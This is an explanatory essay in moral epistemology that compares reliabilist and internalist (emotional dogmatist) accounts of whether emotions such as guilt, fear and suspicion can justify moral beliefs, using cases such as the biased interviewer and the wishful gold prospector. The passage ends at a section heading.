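# Reliabilist and internalist accounts of how emotions justify moral beliefs

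## How an emotion could justify a moral belief, and what each account requires

People often form moral beliefs through emotions. A man who grows indignant at a court ruling may conclude that it was unjust, and a woman who feels remorse may conclude that she treated a friend badly. Philosophers who study moral epistemology, or how people could know moral claims or be justified in believing them, have long disagreed about how good such emotions are as evidence. Immanuel Kant thought that strong emotion makes people more or less blind, and he praised the Stoics for their ideal of apathy. An opposing tradition bases ethical knowledge on emotional experience, and Hutton (2025) names Shaftesbury, Hutcheson and Brentano among its forerunners. Deonna and Teroni (2025) report in *Can Emotions Provide Knowledge, Justification, or Understanding?* that most philosophers of emotion now take the more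 favorable view of emotions, but they disagree about why an emotion should be able to justify a belief. Reliabilists think it can because beliefs based on emotions tend to be true, while internalists think it can because the emotion gives the believer a basis for the belief within her own mind.

### Truth, accuracy, justification and knowledge

Suppose Anna promises to collect a friend from hospital on Friday evening but stays at home to watch a film. Later she feels guilty, and her guilt leads her to believe that she did wrong. *Affective Justification* (Harrison, 2021) uses guilt at a broken promise as one of its introductory examples, and it helps distinguish several things that are easily confused.

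Anna's belief is true if she did wrong, however she came to hold it. If she had tossed a coin to decide whether she had acted wrongly, the resulting belief could still have been true.

The accuracy of Anna's guilt, on the other hand, depends on its track record. If her guilt nearly always follows real wrongdoing, it is an accurate source of beliefs about her own wrongdoing, even if it occasionally produces a false one. For example, her belief that she did wrong would be false if her friend had found a lift and sent a message, which Anna had not yet read, releasing her from the promise.

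The belief is justified if it has adequate support, and that support has to bear on its truth. A patient, for example, may have an excellent practical reason to believe that she will recover, because optimism helps, but no evidence that she will. Philosophers on both sides allow that a justified belief can be false, so Anna's belief might well be justified even in the case of the unread message.

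Knowledge requires more than justification: the belief must also be true, and not merely by luck. Suppose the friend did release Anna from the promise, but Anna broke a different promise that same evening, one she had forgotten making. Her belief that she did wrong that evening is true, and her guilt supports it as well as before, but she is right by accident and so does not know that she did wrong. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) treats justification as necessary but not sufficient for knowledge.

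A reliabilist and an internalist can agree that Anna's belief is true and that her guilt has usually been accurate, but still disagree about whether her belief is justified and what makes it so.

### The justificatory thesis

Reliabilists and internalists can both accept that an emotional experience can give a belief about value immediate but defeasible justification. Harrison calls this the justificatory thesis of emotion, a label borrowed from the philosopher Adam Pelser. Beliefs about value include the beliefs that an act was wrong, that a joke is funny, and that a view is beautiful.

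Justification is immediate when it does not depend on the believer's having justification for other beliefs. In Harrison's example, seeing an insect on your shoulder justifies you in believing that it is there, and you need no prior assurance that your eyes are good at spotting insects. If a friend tells you that there is one on your back, your justification depends on your reasons for trusting her. According to the justificatory thesis, guilt is more like seeing the insect than like hearing the friend's report, so Anna needs no prior justification for thinking her guilt trustworthy or for believing any general moral principle. Cowan's *Epistemic Sentimentalism and Epistemic Reason-Responsiveness* gives a similar case, in which guilt can support the belief that it was wrong to lie to one's partner without help from the belief that lying is wrong in general.

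The justification is also defeasible, or prima facie, which means that it stands unless something defeats it. A defeater is information that removes or weakens a justification. In *Epistemic Perceptualism, Skill and the Regress Problem*, Carter describes a person who admires a stranger and is then told that she herself has swallowed a drug that randomly alters emotional reactions. Her belief that the stranger is admirable was justified until she heard this, but she then loses her support for it. The informant is lying, but on the standard view a defeater need not be true, as long as the person comes to believe it.

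The thesis concerns beliefs about the world, so fear of a snarling dog supports the belief that the dog is fearsome, not merely the belief that one is afraid. It is primarily about whether the emotion supports a proposition, which leaves open whether the person believes the proposition for that reason. Anna might feel guilty but conclude that she did wrong only because her horoscope hinted at it. Her guilt would then support her belief, but she would hold that belief on a bad basis.

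The justification that guilt provides may not be immediate. Anna feels guilty only because she believes that she broke a promise, and if she had no good reason to believe that, her guilt would be defective too. The justification therefore seems to depend on another belief. Cowan adds that it makes sense to ask people why they feel guilty and to expect a reason, whereas nobody asks for a reason for seeing red. Some philosophers conclude that emotions add no evidence of their own. Deonna and Teroni explain this position by comparing an emotion to a messenger who delivers a message along with whatever evidence the senders had for it. A natural reply is that the belief "I broke a promise" contains nothing about wrongness, so it may make guilt reasonable without being enough to justify the moral conclusion. In that case, the guilt does contribute something. Cowan likewise distinguishes being a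 source of new justification from providing justification that is immediate in the full sense. The dependence on another belief weakens the parallel with eyesight but leaves most of the thesis intact, since a defender chiefly needs guilt to lend some support that the bare facts about the promise do not.

### Emotions as perceptions of value

Many who hold that emotions can justify moral beliefs start from the perceptual theory of emotion, on which an emotion is a perceptual experience of a value, or something very like one. On this view, fear is an experience of danger and guilt is an experience of wrongness. Rival theorists identify an emotion with the sensation of bodily changes, as William James did, or with a judgment, as Martha Nussbaum does. Perceptual theorists point out that emotions, like sensory experiences, arise involuntarily, are about something, and feel a certain way. Emotions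 can also persist despite contrary belief. Someone who judges a house spider harmless may still fear it, much as two equal lines in an optical illusion still look unequal to someone who has measured them.

The justificatory thesis doesn't follow from the perceptual theory without a further premise, even though the senses justify beliefs. Carter distinguishes the metaphysical claim that emotions are perceptions of value from the epistemological claim that they justify beliefs about value, and observes that one could accept the first while holding that emotions differ from sight in some way that matters for justification. They might be much less accurate, for instance. Pelser's dissertation, *Emotion, evaluative perception, and epistemic goods*, also states the two claims separately and argues for each. Cowan thinks the perceptual theory gives only some reason to explore whether emotions justify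 beliefs as perceptions do.

The reverse inference is not clearly valid either. Harrison takes no side on what emotions are, assuming only that they represent things as having value and that people feel them. A philosopher could accept both assumptions without calling emotions perceptions.

If emotions represent things as having value, they can get it right or wrong. An emotion is fitting if and only if its object has the value property that the emotion presents it as having. Anger at a gesture is fitting if the gesture is offensive, and Anna's guilt is fitting if she did wrong. Deonna and Teroni, who use the word "appropriate", compare this to truth in judgments. A fitting emotion need not be useful, pleasant or well supported. While the message is unread, Anna's guilt is reasonable but does not fit, because she had been freed from her promise. If she had felt guilty about breaking a promise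 merely because she dreamt of doing so, and she had in fact broken one, her guilt would fit but would have no support.

What makes an emotion fitting depends on what makes things valuable, which is disputed. A father's pride at his daughter's graduation seems to fit partly because of his attachment to her. Indignation at a newspaper report of a man beating a toddler seems to fit whether or not the reader cares about the child. Deonna and Teroni use the first case to show the appeal of subjectivism, on which value depends on people's attitudes, and the second to show the appeal of objectivism, on which it does not. They do not choose between the two views, but the choice matters to a reliabilist, because it would probably be easier for a person's emotions to be accurate about values that depended on that person's own attachments than about values that did not.

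### Where a chain of moral reasons could end

Much of the appeal of the justificatory thesis comes from an old problem about how beliefs are justified. Anna might defend her belief that she did wrong by appealing to her belief that breaking promises is wrong, and defend that by appealing to her belief that people are entitled to rely on one another's word. Someone can always ask what supports the last belief. The series must either go on forever, circle back on itself, or stop at a belief that has no justification or is justified by something other than further beliefs.

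Carter spends little time on the option of an endless series, which finite minds could hardly hold. A circular structure has serious defenders in the coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by belonging to a mutually supporting system. Carter objects that on this view no emotional experience could justify a belief to any degree, and that even critics of the justificatory thesis seldom want to go that far. In his counterexample, you hear a noise from a dresser drawer, open it, and find a hissing cobra. You are now justified in believing that the thing in the drawer is fearsome, though a moment earlier you were not. Carter argues that this belief fits your other beliefs equally well before and after, so coherence cannot explain the difference. His argument seems too quick, because on opening the drawer you also come to believe that it contains a cobra, and a coherentist can point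 to that change in the system.

Carter prefers foundationalism, on which some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and the rest are justified by those. Descartes wanted the foundations to be certain. Emotions rarely if ever provide certainty, so they can support foundational beliefs only in a modest foundationalism, which requires adequate support but allows it to be fallible. Anna's chain of reasons might then end with her guilt.

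Moral philosophers already had an end point available. W. D. Ross and Robert Audi hold that people can grasp some moral truths as self-evident through a kind of rational intuition. Critics, most famously J. L. Mackie, have found this faculty mysterious. An epistemology built on emotions promises to do without any special faculty, since nobody doubts that guilt and indignation exist. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than it seems, because a sceptic who accepts that people feel guilt will still question whether feeling it makes them aware of wrongness.

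A more basic limit of the argument is that emotions can end the regress only if they do justify beliefs. The regress therefore gives philosophers a motive for hoping that the thesis is true, but no evidence that it is. As Cowan concedes, only those who think justification runs in a line from one belief to the next have this motive. Christine Tappolet, a leading perceptual theorist, suggests that little more is needed, because prima facie justification is "quite a minimal epistemic status". Carter replies that the conditions for attaining a low status can still be demanding. A wild guess, for example, does not earn even prima facie justification. Internalists and reliabilists disagree about what distinguishes guilt from a guess.

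### Internalism in two forms

Internalists hold that justification depends only on what is inside the believer's mind. Srinivasan (2020), in *Radical Externalism*, formulates this as the claim that two people who are alike in the relevant mental states cannot differ in justification. The relevant states are those a person can be in whether or not the world is as she takes it to be. They include believing that one broke a promise but not knowing it, since nobody can know what is false. Externalists hold that two people alike in these states can differ, because justification depends at least partly on facts beyond the believer's mental states, such as how often her way of forming beliefs yields truth.

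Internalists differ about which mental states count toward justification. Access internalists count only those the person can discover by introspection, while mental state internalists count them all. Suppose Anna's guilt stems from an unconscious wish for punishment that no amount of reflection would uncover. Of the two, only the mental state internalist can say that the wish affects her justification. Srinivasan treats both positions as kinds of internalism, though an earlier draft of her paper defined internalism by introspective access and so classed the mental state version as externalist. The published paper uses "internalism" alone to mean the access version, which suits the case of emotions because internalists there appeal to something the person can feel.

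Some access internalists require more than awareness of a ground. Laurence BonJour requires the believer to have reason to think that her belief has a reliable basis. This requirement would make immediate justification impossible, because Anna's guilt could then support her belief only with the help of another justified belief about her guilt. An internalist who accepts the justificatory thesis can therefore require only that the believer be aware of the ground.

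### Process reliabilism

The best-known form of externalism is process reliabilism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it as the view that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process forms it. Goldman reached the view by comparing good and bad ways of forming beliefs. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and sound reasoning mostly yield truths. He proposed that this difference in reliability determines whether the resulting beliefs are justified.

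Goldman's fuller theory has two main clauses, because even perfect reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises. A belief is justified if it results from a process that takes no beliefs as inputs and mostly produces true ones. A belief is also justified if it results from a process that takes justified beliefs as inputs and is what Goldman calls conditionally reliable, meaning that it mostly produces true beliefs when its inputs are true. No other beliefs are justified.

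Anna's belief could fall under either clause, depending on where we say the process begins. If it begins with her guilt, the input is a feeling. If it begins with her belief that she broke a promise, the guilt is an intermediate step, and the belief about the promise must also be justified.

If a process produces T true beliefs and F false ones, its reliability is T/(T + F). Goldman doesn't require perfect reliability, but he sets no exact threshold. He also leaves it vague whether to count only the beliefs people actually form or also those they would form in similar circumstances. The fraction doesn't count the wrongs Anna commits without feeling guilty. If someone feels guilty only after her worst acts, and is always right when she does, her guilt is perfectly reliable by this measure even though she overlooks most of what she does wrong.

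A process's reliability also depends on how broadly one describes the process. Anna's belief could count as a case of trusting one's emotions, trusting guilt, trusting guilt about promises, or trusting guilt on a Friday, and these may differ in reliability. If the description is so narrow that the process occurs only once, its reliability must be either zero or one. Goldman says that people ordinarily think of processes in broad terms, but admits that he has no precise rule for choosing a description.

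On Goldman's theory, Anna does not need to know any of this. A belief can be justified even if the person holding it cannot say what justifies it, for example because she has long forgotten her original evidence. The theory's clauses also do not mention feelings. Goldman does list "reliance on emotional attachment" among the faulty processes, but he presumably means the way fondness for a person or a cause distorts beliefs about other matters. Whether guilt reliably indicates one's own wrongdoing is a separate question, and a reliabilist has to answer it by looking at how often people who feel guilty have done wrong.

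### The two conditions for emotional justification

The internalist account of emotions begins from phenomenal conservatism, a principle Michael Huemer proposed for experience and intuition generally. It holds that if it seems to S that p, and nothing defeats this, then S has at least some justification for believing p. A seeming is different from a belief, since two lines in an optical illusion can seem unequal even to someone who believes they are equal. Huemer describes seemings as having a certain forcefulness, as if what they present were really there, and this felt quality is what justifies the belief.

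Put an emotion in place of the seeming and the result is emotional dogmatism. Let e be a proposition that ascribes some value property to an object or event, for instance that Anna's staying at home was wrong. Harrison's condition then comes to this:

*If S's emotional experience makes it seem to her that e, and S has no defeater, then S has at least some justification for believing e.*

The label comes from Brogaard and Chudnoff (2016), in *Against Emotional Dogmatism*, who reject the view. "Dogmatism" here means that a person may take her experience at face value without first proving that she can trust it. The obvious challenge is to explain why a feeling should bear on the truth of anything. Kriegel, in *The Limits of Experience*, raises this challenge even for vision, and argues that visual experiences justify beliefs partly because people also have justified background beliefs that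 such experiences indicate the truth. If the same is true of guilt, Anna's guilt may still support her belief, but not by its feel alone.

A reliabilist has a direct answer to that challenge, since the bearing on truth is built into the account. Harrison's condition for emotional reliabilism is, in substance:

*S's emotional experience can give her immediate, defeasible justification for believing e if and only if basing beliefs about value on emotional experience is a reliable process.*

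In his version of the reliabilist condition, Cowan requires a reliable process to produce the emotional experience, whereas Harrison requires the process that ends in the belief to be reliable. A broken promise leads to a belief in two stages, from the act to the guilt and from the guilt to the belief, and either can go wrong. For example, a woman whose guilt is always fitting might habitually infer from it that she is a worthless person. Her emotions would meet Cowan's condition, but the beliefs she infers from them would not meet Harrison's.

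Emotional dogmatism, as stated, gives only a sufficient condition, so a belief about value might also be justified in other ways. Emotional reliabilism gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for emotions to justify beliefs, so one can object either that emotions can justify beliefs without meeting it or that they can meet it without justifying beliefs.

It is hard to say who holds which view, because much of the literature defends the claim that emotions justify beliefs without settling what makes them able to. Tappolet writes that emotions "allow us to be aware of certain features of the world", which sounds like dogmatism. Sabine Döring argues that emotions can justify beliefs because, like sense perceptions, they represent the world as being a certain way, and Deonna and Teroni class both her and Tappolet as internalists. Catherine Elgin's account has elements of both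 views: she calls emotions "initially tenable" because people who feel them tend to credit them, but she also wants them to be "reliably correlated" with how things are. Pelser is the most disputed case. Deonna and Teroni list him as an internalist, while Harrison reads him as a reliabilist because he defends emotions at length against the charge of unreliability, though she grants that he takes the justificatory thesis to be compatible with many theories of both kinds. Michael Brady reads the thesis in a reliabilist way and rejects it. Harrison accepts neither condition and, like Carter, appeals instead to the person's emotional competence, a learned and reliable ability to respond to a kind of value with the fitting emotion.

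Feeling and reliability can vary independently, so the accounts can be compared using four cases. Anna feels guilty, and her guilt is usually right. Ben feels just as guilty, but he grew up in a household that treated every pleasure as a sin, and his guilt is usually wrong. Clara feels nothing after doing something wrong but simply finds herself believing that she has done wrong, and she is nearly always right. Dan forms such beliefs in the same unfeeling way and is nearly always mistaken. In these cases, none of them has a defeater or any other evidence about what they did.

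| | Reliable | Unreliable |
|---|---|---|
| Felt | Anna. Dogmatist: justified, because of how her guilt makes things seem. Reliabilist: justified, because her guilt usually leads to true beliefs. | Ben. Dogmatist: justified, so long as he learns nothing that discredits his guilt. Reliabilist: not justified. |
| Unfelt | Clara. Dogmatist: not justified, since nothing seems to her to be so in the required way. Process reliabilist: justified. | Dan. Dogmatist: not justified. Reliabilist: not justified. |

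The entry for Clara rests on Goldman's general theory. Harrison's formulation of emotional reliabilism does not cover her because it sets a condition on emotional experience, and she has none. Cowan's version also requires an experience. A reliabilist about emotions must therefore decide why the condition mentions experience. If the word only identifies the topic, Clara's belief is as well justified as Anna's, but if the feeling is part of what justifies Anna's belief, the account needs more than reliability.

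## An interviewer's bad feeling about a candidate: whether felt experience is enough

Michael Brady, a leading critic of the justificatory thesis, imagines an interviewer on a hiring committee who gets a bad feeling about a candidate. The feeling makes the candidate seem dishonest. Few people would think the feeling alone justifies believing this, but emotional dogmatism seems to imply that it does. Harrison develops the case by asking where the feeling might have come from.

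Suppose one committee member is suspicious because the candidate avoids the panel's gaze, talks too much and smirks. These really are signs of dishonesty in this candidate, though the member could not list them if asked. A second member is suspicious because the candidate is a woman and he has a bias against women that he is unaware of. *Emotion and the new epistemic challenge from cognitive penetrability* (2014) argues that some emotions fail to justify beliefs because of how they arose, and his suspicion seems to be one of them.

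The two suspicions feel alike. Each makes the candidate seem dishonest, and neither interviewer has a defeater. According to emotional dogmatism, only these facts matter, so both interviewers have the same prima facie justification. Yet the observant interviewer seems to have something that the biased one lacks. The difference can't be that she is right, because if the candidate is dishonest, both interviewers are right.

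### Two prospectors and a dilemma

Peter Markie raised the same problem for ordinary vision, with a case that Carter applies to the emotions. Two people are panning for gold, and a nugget turns up in the pan. One has learned to recognise gold by sight, so the nugget looks like gold to her. The other has no such training, but he wants so badly to find gold that it looks like gold to him too. By Huemer's principle, both have prima facie justification for believing that the nugget is gold. Markie finds this unacceptable. Wanting the nugget to be gold is no reason to believe that it is, and it would be strange if the wish could become a reason by changing how the nugget looks.

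Markie also asks why seemings should justify beliefs when desires, imaginings and guesses do not. He thinks the phenomenal conservative can reply only that seemings just do. Ali Hasan and Richard Fumerton make a similar point about fear: fearing that there are ghosts does not give someone any justification for believing in them. This example is less damaging to emotional dogmatism than it looks, because a dogmatist about emotions holds that fear supports beliefs about danger and can deny that it supports the belief that the feared thing exists.

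Carter uses Markie's case to pose a dilemma for anyone who bases the justificatory thesis on phenomenal conservatism. Huemer meant his principle to cover perceptual seemings, memories and intellectual intuitions. If a philosopher loosens the principle to cover emotional seemings as well, Markie's counterexample becomes even harder to answer. If she tightens it to exclude the wishful prospector, every seeming must meet a stricter standard, and emotions may no longer meet it. Carter adds that it would not be enough to say that emotions provide some justification without saying whether they can end a regress of reasons, because ending the regress was much of the point.

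The dilemma challenges dogmatism more than it refutes it. The wishful prospector's seeming is visual, so a dogmatist cannot exclude it merely by limiting the principle to the three kinds of seeming Huemer had in mind. To exclude it, she has to separate good visual seemings from bad ones, and whatever feature separates them might also separate the observant interviewer's suspicion from the biased interviewer's. Given Carter's argument, she can either look for that feature or accept that both prospectors and both interviewers have prima facie justification.

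### Leaving the work to defeaters

The verdict is easier to accept than it may sound. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, the intuitive idea behind the principle is that it makes sense to assume that things are as they seem until one has reasons for doubt. The biased interviewer has no such reasons yet. If a colleague shows him that over ten years he has distrusted far more women than men, he will have one, and he will lose the justification his suspicion gave him. A dogmatist can add that prima facie justification is a modest status, and that people who object to the verdict are probably thinking of justification all things considered.

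This last point helps the dogmatist less than it seems to. In the case as described, nothing defeats the biased interviewer's justification, so as far as the dogmatist can tell, his belief is justified all things considered. The dogmatist might reply that every educated adult now knows that interviewers are prone to bias, and that this general knowledge is a defeater. But the observant interviewer knows this too. If it defeats his justification, it also defeats hers, and neither interviewer is better justified than the other.

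Harrison raises a further problem for dogmatism. A weak-willed woman lives among racists and badly wants to belong. She listens to their propaganda and attends their celebrations, until people of a certain ethnicity habitually seem to her to be acting suspiciously. At first she knows that her wish to fit in has produced these seemings, and this knowledge is a defeater. Years later she has forgotten how they began, so the defeater is gone. The dogmatist must then say that her suspicions justify her beliefs, and that she gained this justification by forgetting.

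Harrison offers a parallel case in which nobody does anything wrong, since the woman's case might seem persuasive because of her moral failings or her failure to inquire properly, rather than because she lacks justification. Someone who longs to be liked comes to believe that anyone who remembers his name is deeply fond of him, so he feels joy whenever a person uses it. The joy makes it seem to him that something very good has happened. It gives him no justification while he remembers that wishful thinking caused it, but it does once he forgets. He is not blameworthy, and he is hardly conducting an inquiry, since he feels the joy without ever wondering what the other person thinks of him. Harrison therefore concludes that the fault must lie in the justification itself.

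To handle some cases of forgetting, Huemer proposes that a belief is justified only if the person was justified in adopting it and has been justified in retaining it ever since. On this view, a belief that began as wishful thinking stays unjustified even after the person forgets its origin. Harrison points out that the proposal doesn't cover the woman among the racists, because she isn't retaining an old belief. Each time she meets someone new, she forms a new belief from a new seeming.

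It is harder to say how much this should trouble an internalist. Someone who has forgotten that her watch is broken seems reasonable when she reads the time from it, although she would not have been the day before, when she still remembered. Anyone who ties justification to what a person can now discover by reflection has already accepted that forgetting can change whether a belief is justified. Harrison's cases differ in that the believer's own wish corrupted the source, and many readers will think that matters. But that difference lies in the history of the belief, which access internalists exclude once the believer can no longer discover it by reflection. The cases show an unwelcome consequence of the verdict, but an internalist who accepted that consequence for the watch may accept it here too.

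### Requiring awareness of what makes the belief true

A dogmatist who won't accept this consequence can require more of an experience before it justifies a belief. The best-developed proposal comes from Elijah Chudnoff, who begins with differences between ordinary perceptions. When you hear a siren wailing, it seems to you that a siren is wailing, and you also seem to be aware of what makes this true. Now suppose you see a cat behind a picket fence. Your experience represents the cat as having parts that the pickets hide, but you do not seem to see those parts. An antique dealer may look at a desk and see it as eighteenth-century French work, but she does not seem to see it being made. Brogaard and Chudnoff hold that only the siren case gives immediate justification. The dealer's belief about the desk's age depends on what she knows about antiques.

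Philosophers call whatever makes a proposition true its truth-maker. Adapted to emotions, Chudnoff's requirement yields a restricted emotional dogmatism:

*S's emotional experience can give her immediate, defeasible justification for believing e if and only if it makes it seem to her that e and makes it seem to her that she is aware of a truth-maker for e.*

The requirement concerns how things seem to a person, so it is still internalist. Someone who hallucinates a siren meets the requirement as fully as someone who hears a real one.

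In the gold case, a pebble is gold because of its chemical composition, which nobody seems to see. Under the restriction, the wishful prospector therefore has no immediate justification, as Markie wanted. The unwelcome result is that the expert has none either. Like the antique dealer, she must owe her justification to what she has learned, so her advantage over the wishful prospector comes from her knowledge of gold and not from her experience.

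#### Whether emotions bring any awareness of their own

Brogaard and Chudnoff argue that no emotion could meet the requirement. Their argument depends on a distinction between what an experience represents and what it makes a person aware of. On their account, a person is aware of something when it stands out from its surroundings in a way that lets her think of it simply as "that". A hiker in Costa Rica may look straight at a camouflaged toad without being aware of it. When it jumps, it stands out from the leaves, and she can think "that is greenish brown".

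They then ask what a frightened person is aware of. In their view, an emotion is an experience of one's body or mind responding to an object, and it attributes a value to the object through that response. Someone afraid of a snake is aware of the snake through sight, of her tightening throat through bodily sensation, and of her alarming thoughts through introspection. Her fear connects these things and represents the snake as threatening, but it does not make her aware of anything else. They borrow an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a child mishears his nurse and takes a bit of red satin on the stairs for a bit of Satan. His terror does not make him aware of Satan. He is aware only of the satin, through sight.

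The frightened person could still meet the requirement if one of these other experiences made her seem aware that the snake is fearsome. Brogaard and Chudnoff deny that any does. To be fearsome, a snake must merit fear, not merely cause it. Whether it merits fear depends on what it can do, for instance whether it is venomous, and no one can see that just by looking. They conclude that the restricted principle might be true but would have no use, because no emotion ever satisfies it.

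Whether they are right depends on what emotions feel like, and people disagree about that. Mitchell, in *The Epistemology of Emotional Experience*, argues that many emotions include a sense of being merited. A person who fears a dog she sees as dangerous feels her fear as the right response to something about the dog. Mitchell contrasts her with a man with a spider phobia, whose revulsion feels like a mere habit that spiders set off and makes no sense even to him. The contrast is recognisable, and it suggests that merit can show up in experience after all. But it doesn't distinguish the interviewers, because a biased man's suspicion can also feel thoroughly merited, and is more likely to if he hasn't noticed his bias.

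Brogaard and Chudnoff's second argument concerns resistance to evidence rather than awareness. Perceptual experiences may justify beliefs immediately because they persist despite contrary evidence, as in the illusion of the two lines. Some emotions persist in the same way. Their friend Ethan knows that flying is safer than riding a tractor but is terrified on every flight. Brogaard and Chudnoff reply that Ethan's fear resists the evidence only because it is irrational, so its resistance doesn't help it justify a belief. A rational person's fear tends to change with the evidence, and so lacks the stability that is supposed to give perception its authority. The argument is weakest where it relies on the idea that resisting evidence could make an experience able to justify beliefs. Prejudices also resist evidence, and a dogmatist could drop the idea without giving up anything she needs.

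#### Harrison's dilemma about truth-makers

Harrison also rejects restricted dogmatism, but she prefers not to rely on claims about how emotions feel. She asks instead what the truth-maker for a belief about value is meant to be. When someone believes that a snake is fearsome, the truth-maker could be its fearsomeness, which is an evaluative property, or the non-evaluative features that make it fearsome, such as its fangs and aggressive movements.

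If the truth-maker is the evaluative property, the extra requirement excludes nothing. An emotion that makes the candidate seem dishonest already makes it seem that one is aware of her dishonesty. Harrison asks what else it could mean for her to seem dishonest in this way. The biased interviewer therefore meets the requirement as easily as the observant one. Only the observant interviewer's impression comes from real signs, but that is a difference in what caused their experiences, and the requirement concerns only how things seem.

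If the truth-maker is the set of underlying features, the biased interviewer's feeling does not justify believing that a candidate is dishonest, because seeming to notice that she is a woman is not seeming to notice anything that would make her dishonest. But this view also excludes many emotions that ought to count. Fear of a snake may bring its fangs and movements vividly to mind, but awe at a painting rarely brings an awareness of everything that makes it beautiful, and people often laugh without knowing quite what is funny. Harrison thinks these emotions can support beliefs about value, and a theory that counts only emotions like fear of a snake and disgust at sour milk would explain very little of what people believe about value. It would also exclude the observant interviewer's feeling, since she cannot say what she has noticed.

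The natural compromise is to require people to identify only roughly what they are responding to. Someone who is laughing can at least point to the remark and its timing. Harrison replies that the biased interviewer can also point to something, perhaps by saying that there is just something about the candidate. A particular remark is more specific than "something", so a requirement could distinguish the two cases, but the line would be hard to draw.

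Another weakness is that even the strict reading does not reliably exclude bias. A prejudiced interviewer may see a nervous smile as a smirk and a thoughtful pause as evasion. He would then seem to be aware of features that, if real, would make the candidate dishonest. Seeming awareness is enough to meet the requirement, as it must be if the hallucinated siren is to count, so he would meet it.

#### Two restrictions on where the seeming comes from

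Other dogmatists hold that whether a seeming justifies a belief immediately depends on how the seeming arose. Matthew McGrath observes that the wishful prospector jumps from a modest seeming, that there is a yellowish pebble, to the seeming that there is a gold nugget. If these were beliefs, the jump would be a bad inference. McGrath calls such a transition between seemings quasi-inferential. He holds that a seeming reached in this way can at best pass on support from the seeming it started from, so only seemings without such a basis justify beliefs immediately.

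Harrison doubts that any emotion would qualify. One cannot fear a snake without first perceiving or thinking of it, and the felt danger seems to come from what one has perceived. On McGrath's account, the interviewers still differ, because "she smirked and avoided our eyes" supports "she is dishonest" and "she is a woman" does not. This is a considerable success, but it comes from the quality of the transition, so the justification is no longer immediate and the feeling no longer provides it.

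On Markie's own proposal, a seeming justifies a belief only when it comes from knowing how to recognise the property in question, which requires background information about what things with that property look like. The observant interviewer would need to know how to detect dishonesty and have grounds for thinking that the signs she responds to indicate it. Harrison objects that those grounds could justify her belief without any feeling. Each restriction that separates the two interviewers relies on something other than how their suspicions feel.

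### "Why are you angry?"

A separate objection to emotional dogmatism would apply even if no emotion were biased. It starts from Cowan's contrast between guilt and seeing red, which is that people expect reasons for emotions but not for perceptions. If an emotion needs reasons, it seems unable to justify a belief without needing justification itself, as emotional dogmatism says it can.

Brady holds that it always makes sense to ask for such reasons, and notes that people look for them unprompted. Someone who hears a noise downstairs at night and feels afraid will usually listen for other noises and try to think of harmless causes. Only a strange and paranoid person would treat every such fear as sufficient reason to believe he was in danger. Brogaard and Chudnoff extend the point to guilt and anger. They think it is rational to examine these feelings before condemning oneself or retaliating.

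This habit of checking is weaker evidence than it may appear. A person who remembers turning off the stove may still go back to look because a mistake would be serious, even though her memory gave her some justification for believing it was off. Fear and anger often concern matters where mistakes are serious too. The habit does show that people seldom treat an emotion as sufficient by itself, which fits the view that emotions give beliefs only slight support.

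Brady's other argument relies on neo-sentimentalism, the view that judging a dog to be dangerous is partly judging that fear of it is appropriate. If fear gave you a reason to believe that the dog is dangerous, it would also give you a reason to believe that your fear is appropriate, which Brady thinks is absurd.

#### Cowan: dependent but still a source

Cowan grants that emotions are responsive to reasons. His example is James, who reveals intimate details about his partner to colleagues at a Christmas party and is then overcome with guilt. If someone asks James why he feels guilty, he will say that he broke his partner's trust. His guilt depends on his belief that he did so, as Anna's depends on her belief about the promise. But Cowan argues that the guilt can still justify James's belief that he acted wrongly, even if he doesn't already have justification for another belief about what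 is right or wrong.

Cowan admits that guilt does not end the regress outright on this account, because the emotion itself depends on further reasons. The chain of reasons runs from a belief about wrongness, through guilt, to beliefs about what James said and to whom, which memory can support. That may be enough for a philosopher who wants to know how moral beliefs could get started.

It is hard to keep the lower part of the chain free of values. Cowan lists the commitments behind James's guilt: that his partner is deeply important to him, that she does not want strangers to know about her private life, and that trust is important in a relationship. He says none of these directly supports the conclusion that James acted wrongly. But the last comes close. If James must be justified in thinking that trust is important, his guilt draws on a value he already accepts, and it is less clear that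 the guilt contributes a new one.

Dependence alone also does not distinguish the interviewers. The biased interviewer correctly perceives that the candidate is a woman, but goes wrong in moving from that perception to suspicion. Cowan offers two ways to assess such a step. We can check whether steps of that kind usually lead from accurate starting points to accurate emotions, or whether the resulting emotion has something like the presentational feel of perception. Only the first test, which is reliabilist, distinguishes the interviewers. Cowan concedes that if the feel doesn't matter, a bare value judgment might have the same basis as an emotion and be just as well supported.

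He answers the objection that emotions would justify themselves by arguing that something can have the power to confer a status on others but not on itself. A judge may sentence other people but not herself, and a Catholic priest cannot hear his own confession. Similarly, fear might support the belief that a dog is dangerous, but that belief could give the fear only the support it had received from it. These analogies show that such an arrangement is possible but don't explain why it should hold for emotions.

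#### Mitchell: emotions for which nobody needs a reason

Mitchell denies that it is always appropriate to ask for a reason. Suppose a woman is crying because someone close to her has just died, and an acquaintance who knows this asks why she is sad about the death. The question seems out of place, and she could hardly say more than that the death is sad. Mitchell thinks her grief is sufficiently justified as it stands. Brady holds that emotions can never be conclusive reasons for beliefs about value, so a single counterexample would refute him.

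One could object that the question is pointless only because everyone already knows that such a death is bad. Mitchell replies that the woman's grief expresses something more personal, that this death is a loss for her, and that this cannot be separated from her feeling it as one. That may be true, but an acquaintance who knows how close they were has good grounds to believe that the death is a loss for her before he sees her cry. The example shows that some emotions need no defence in conversation, but it doesn't settle whether the emotion or the shared background knowledge provides the justification.

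Mitchell agrees that most emotions invite questions, and he explains why. Fear presents a thing as dangerous to oneself, so it can be wrong about the thing or about one's own position. A house spider, for example, may be dangerous to flies but not to the person who fears it. Emotions also involve a felt approval or disapproval that ordinary vision lacks. Both features add ways to be wrong, and so more occasions for questions. On this explanation, the questions arise because emotions are easier to defeat than perceptions, which is compatible with emotions justifying beliefs when nothing defeats them.

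He answers the charge that emotions justify themselves by distinguishing the fear from the fact that one is afraid. The fact that I am afraid is a fact about me, and it is poor evidence that a dog is dangerous. But when I am afraid, I experience the dog as dangerous, and that experience can count in favour of believing that it is, much as seeing a red ball counts in favour of believing that it is red. If this is right, citing the experience is no more circular for fear than for sight.

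#### Milona: reasons to attend

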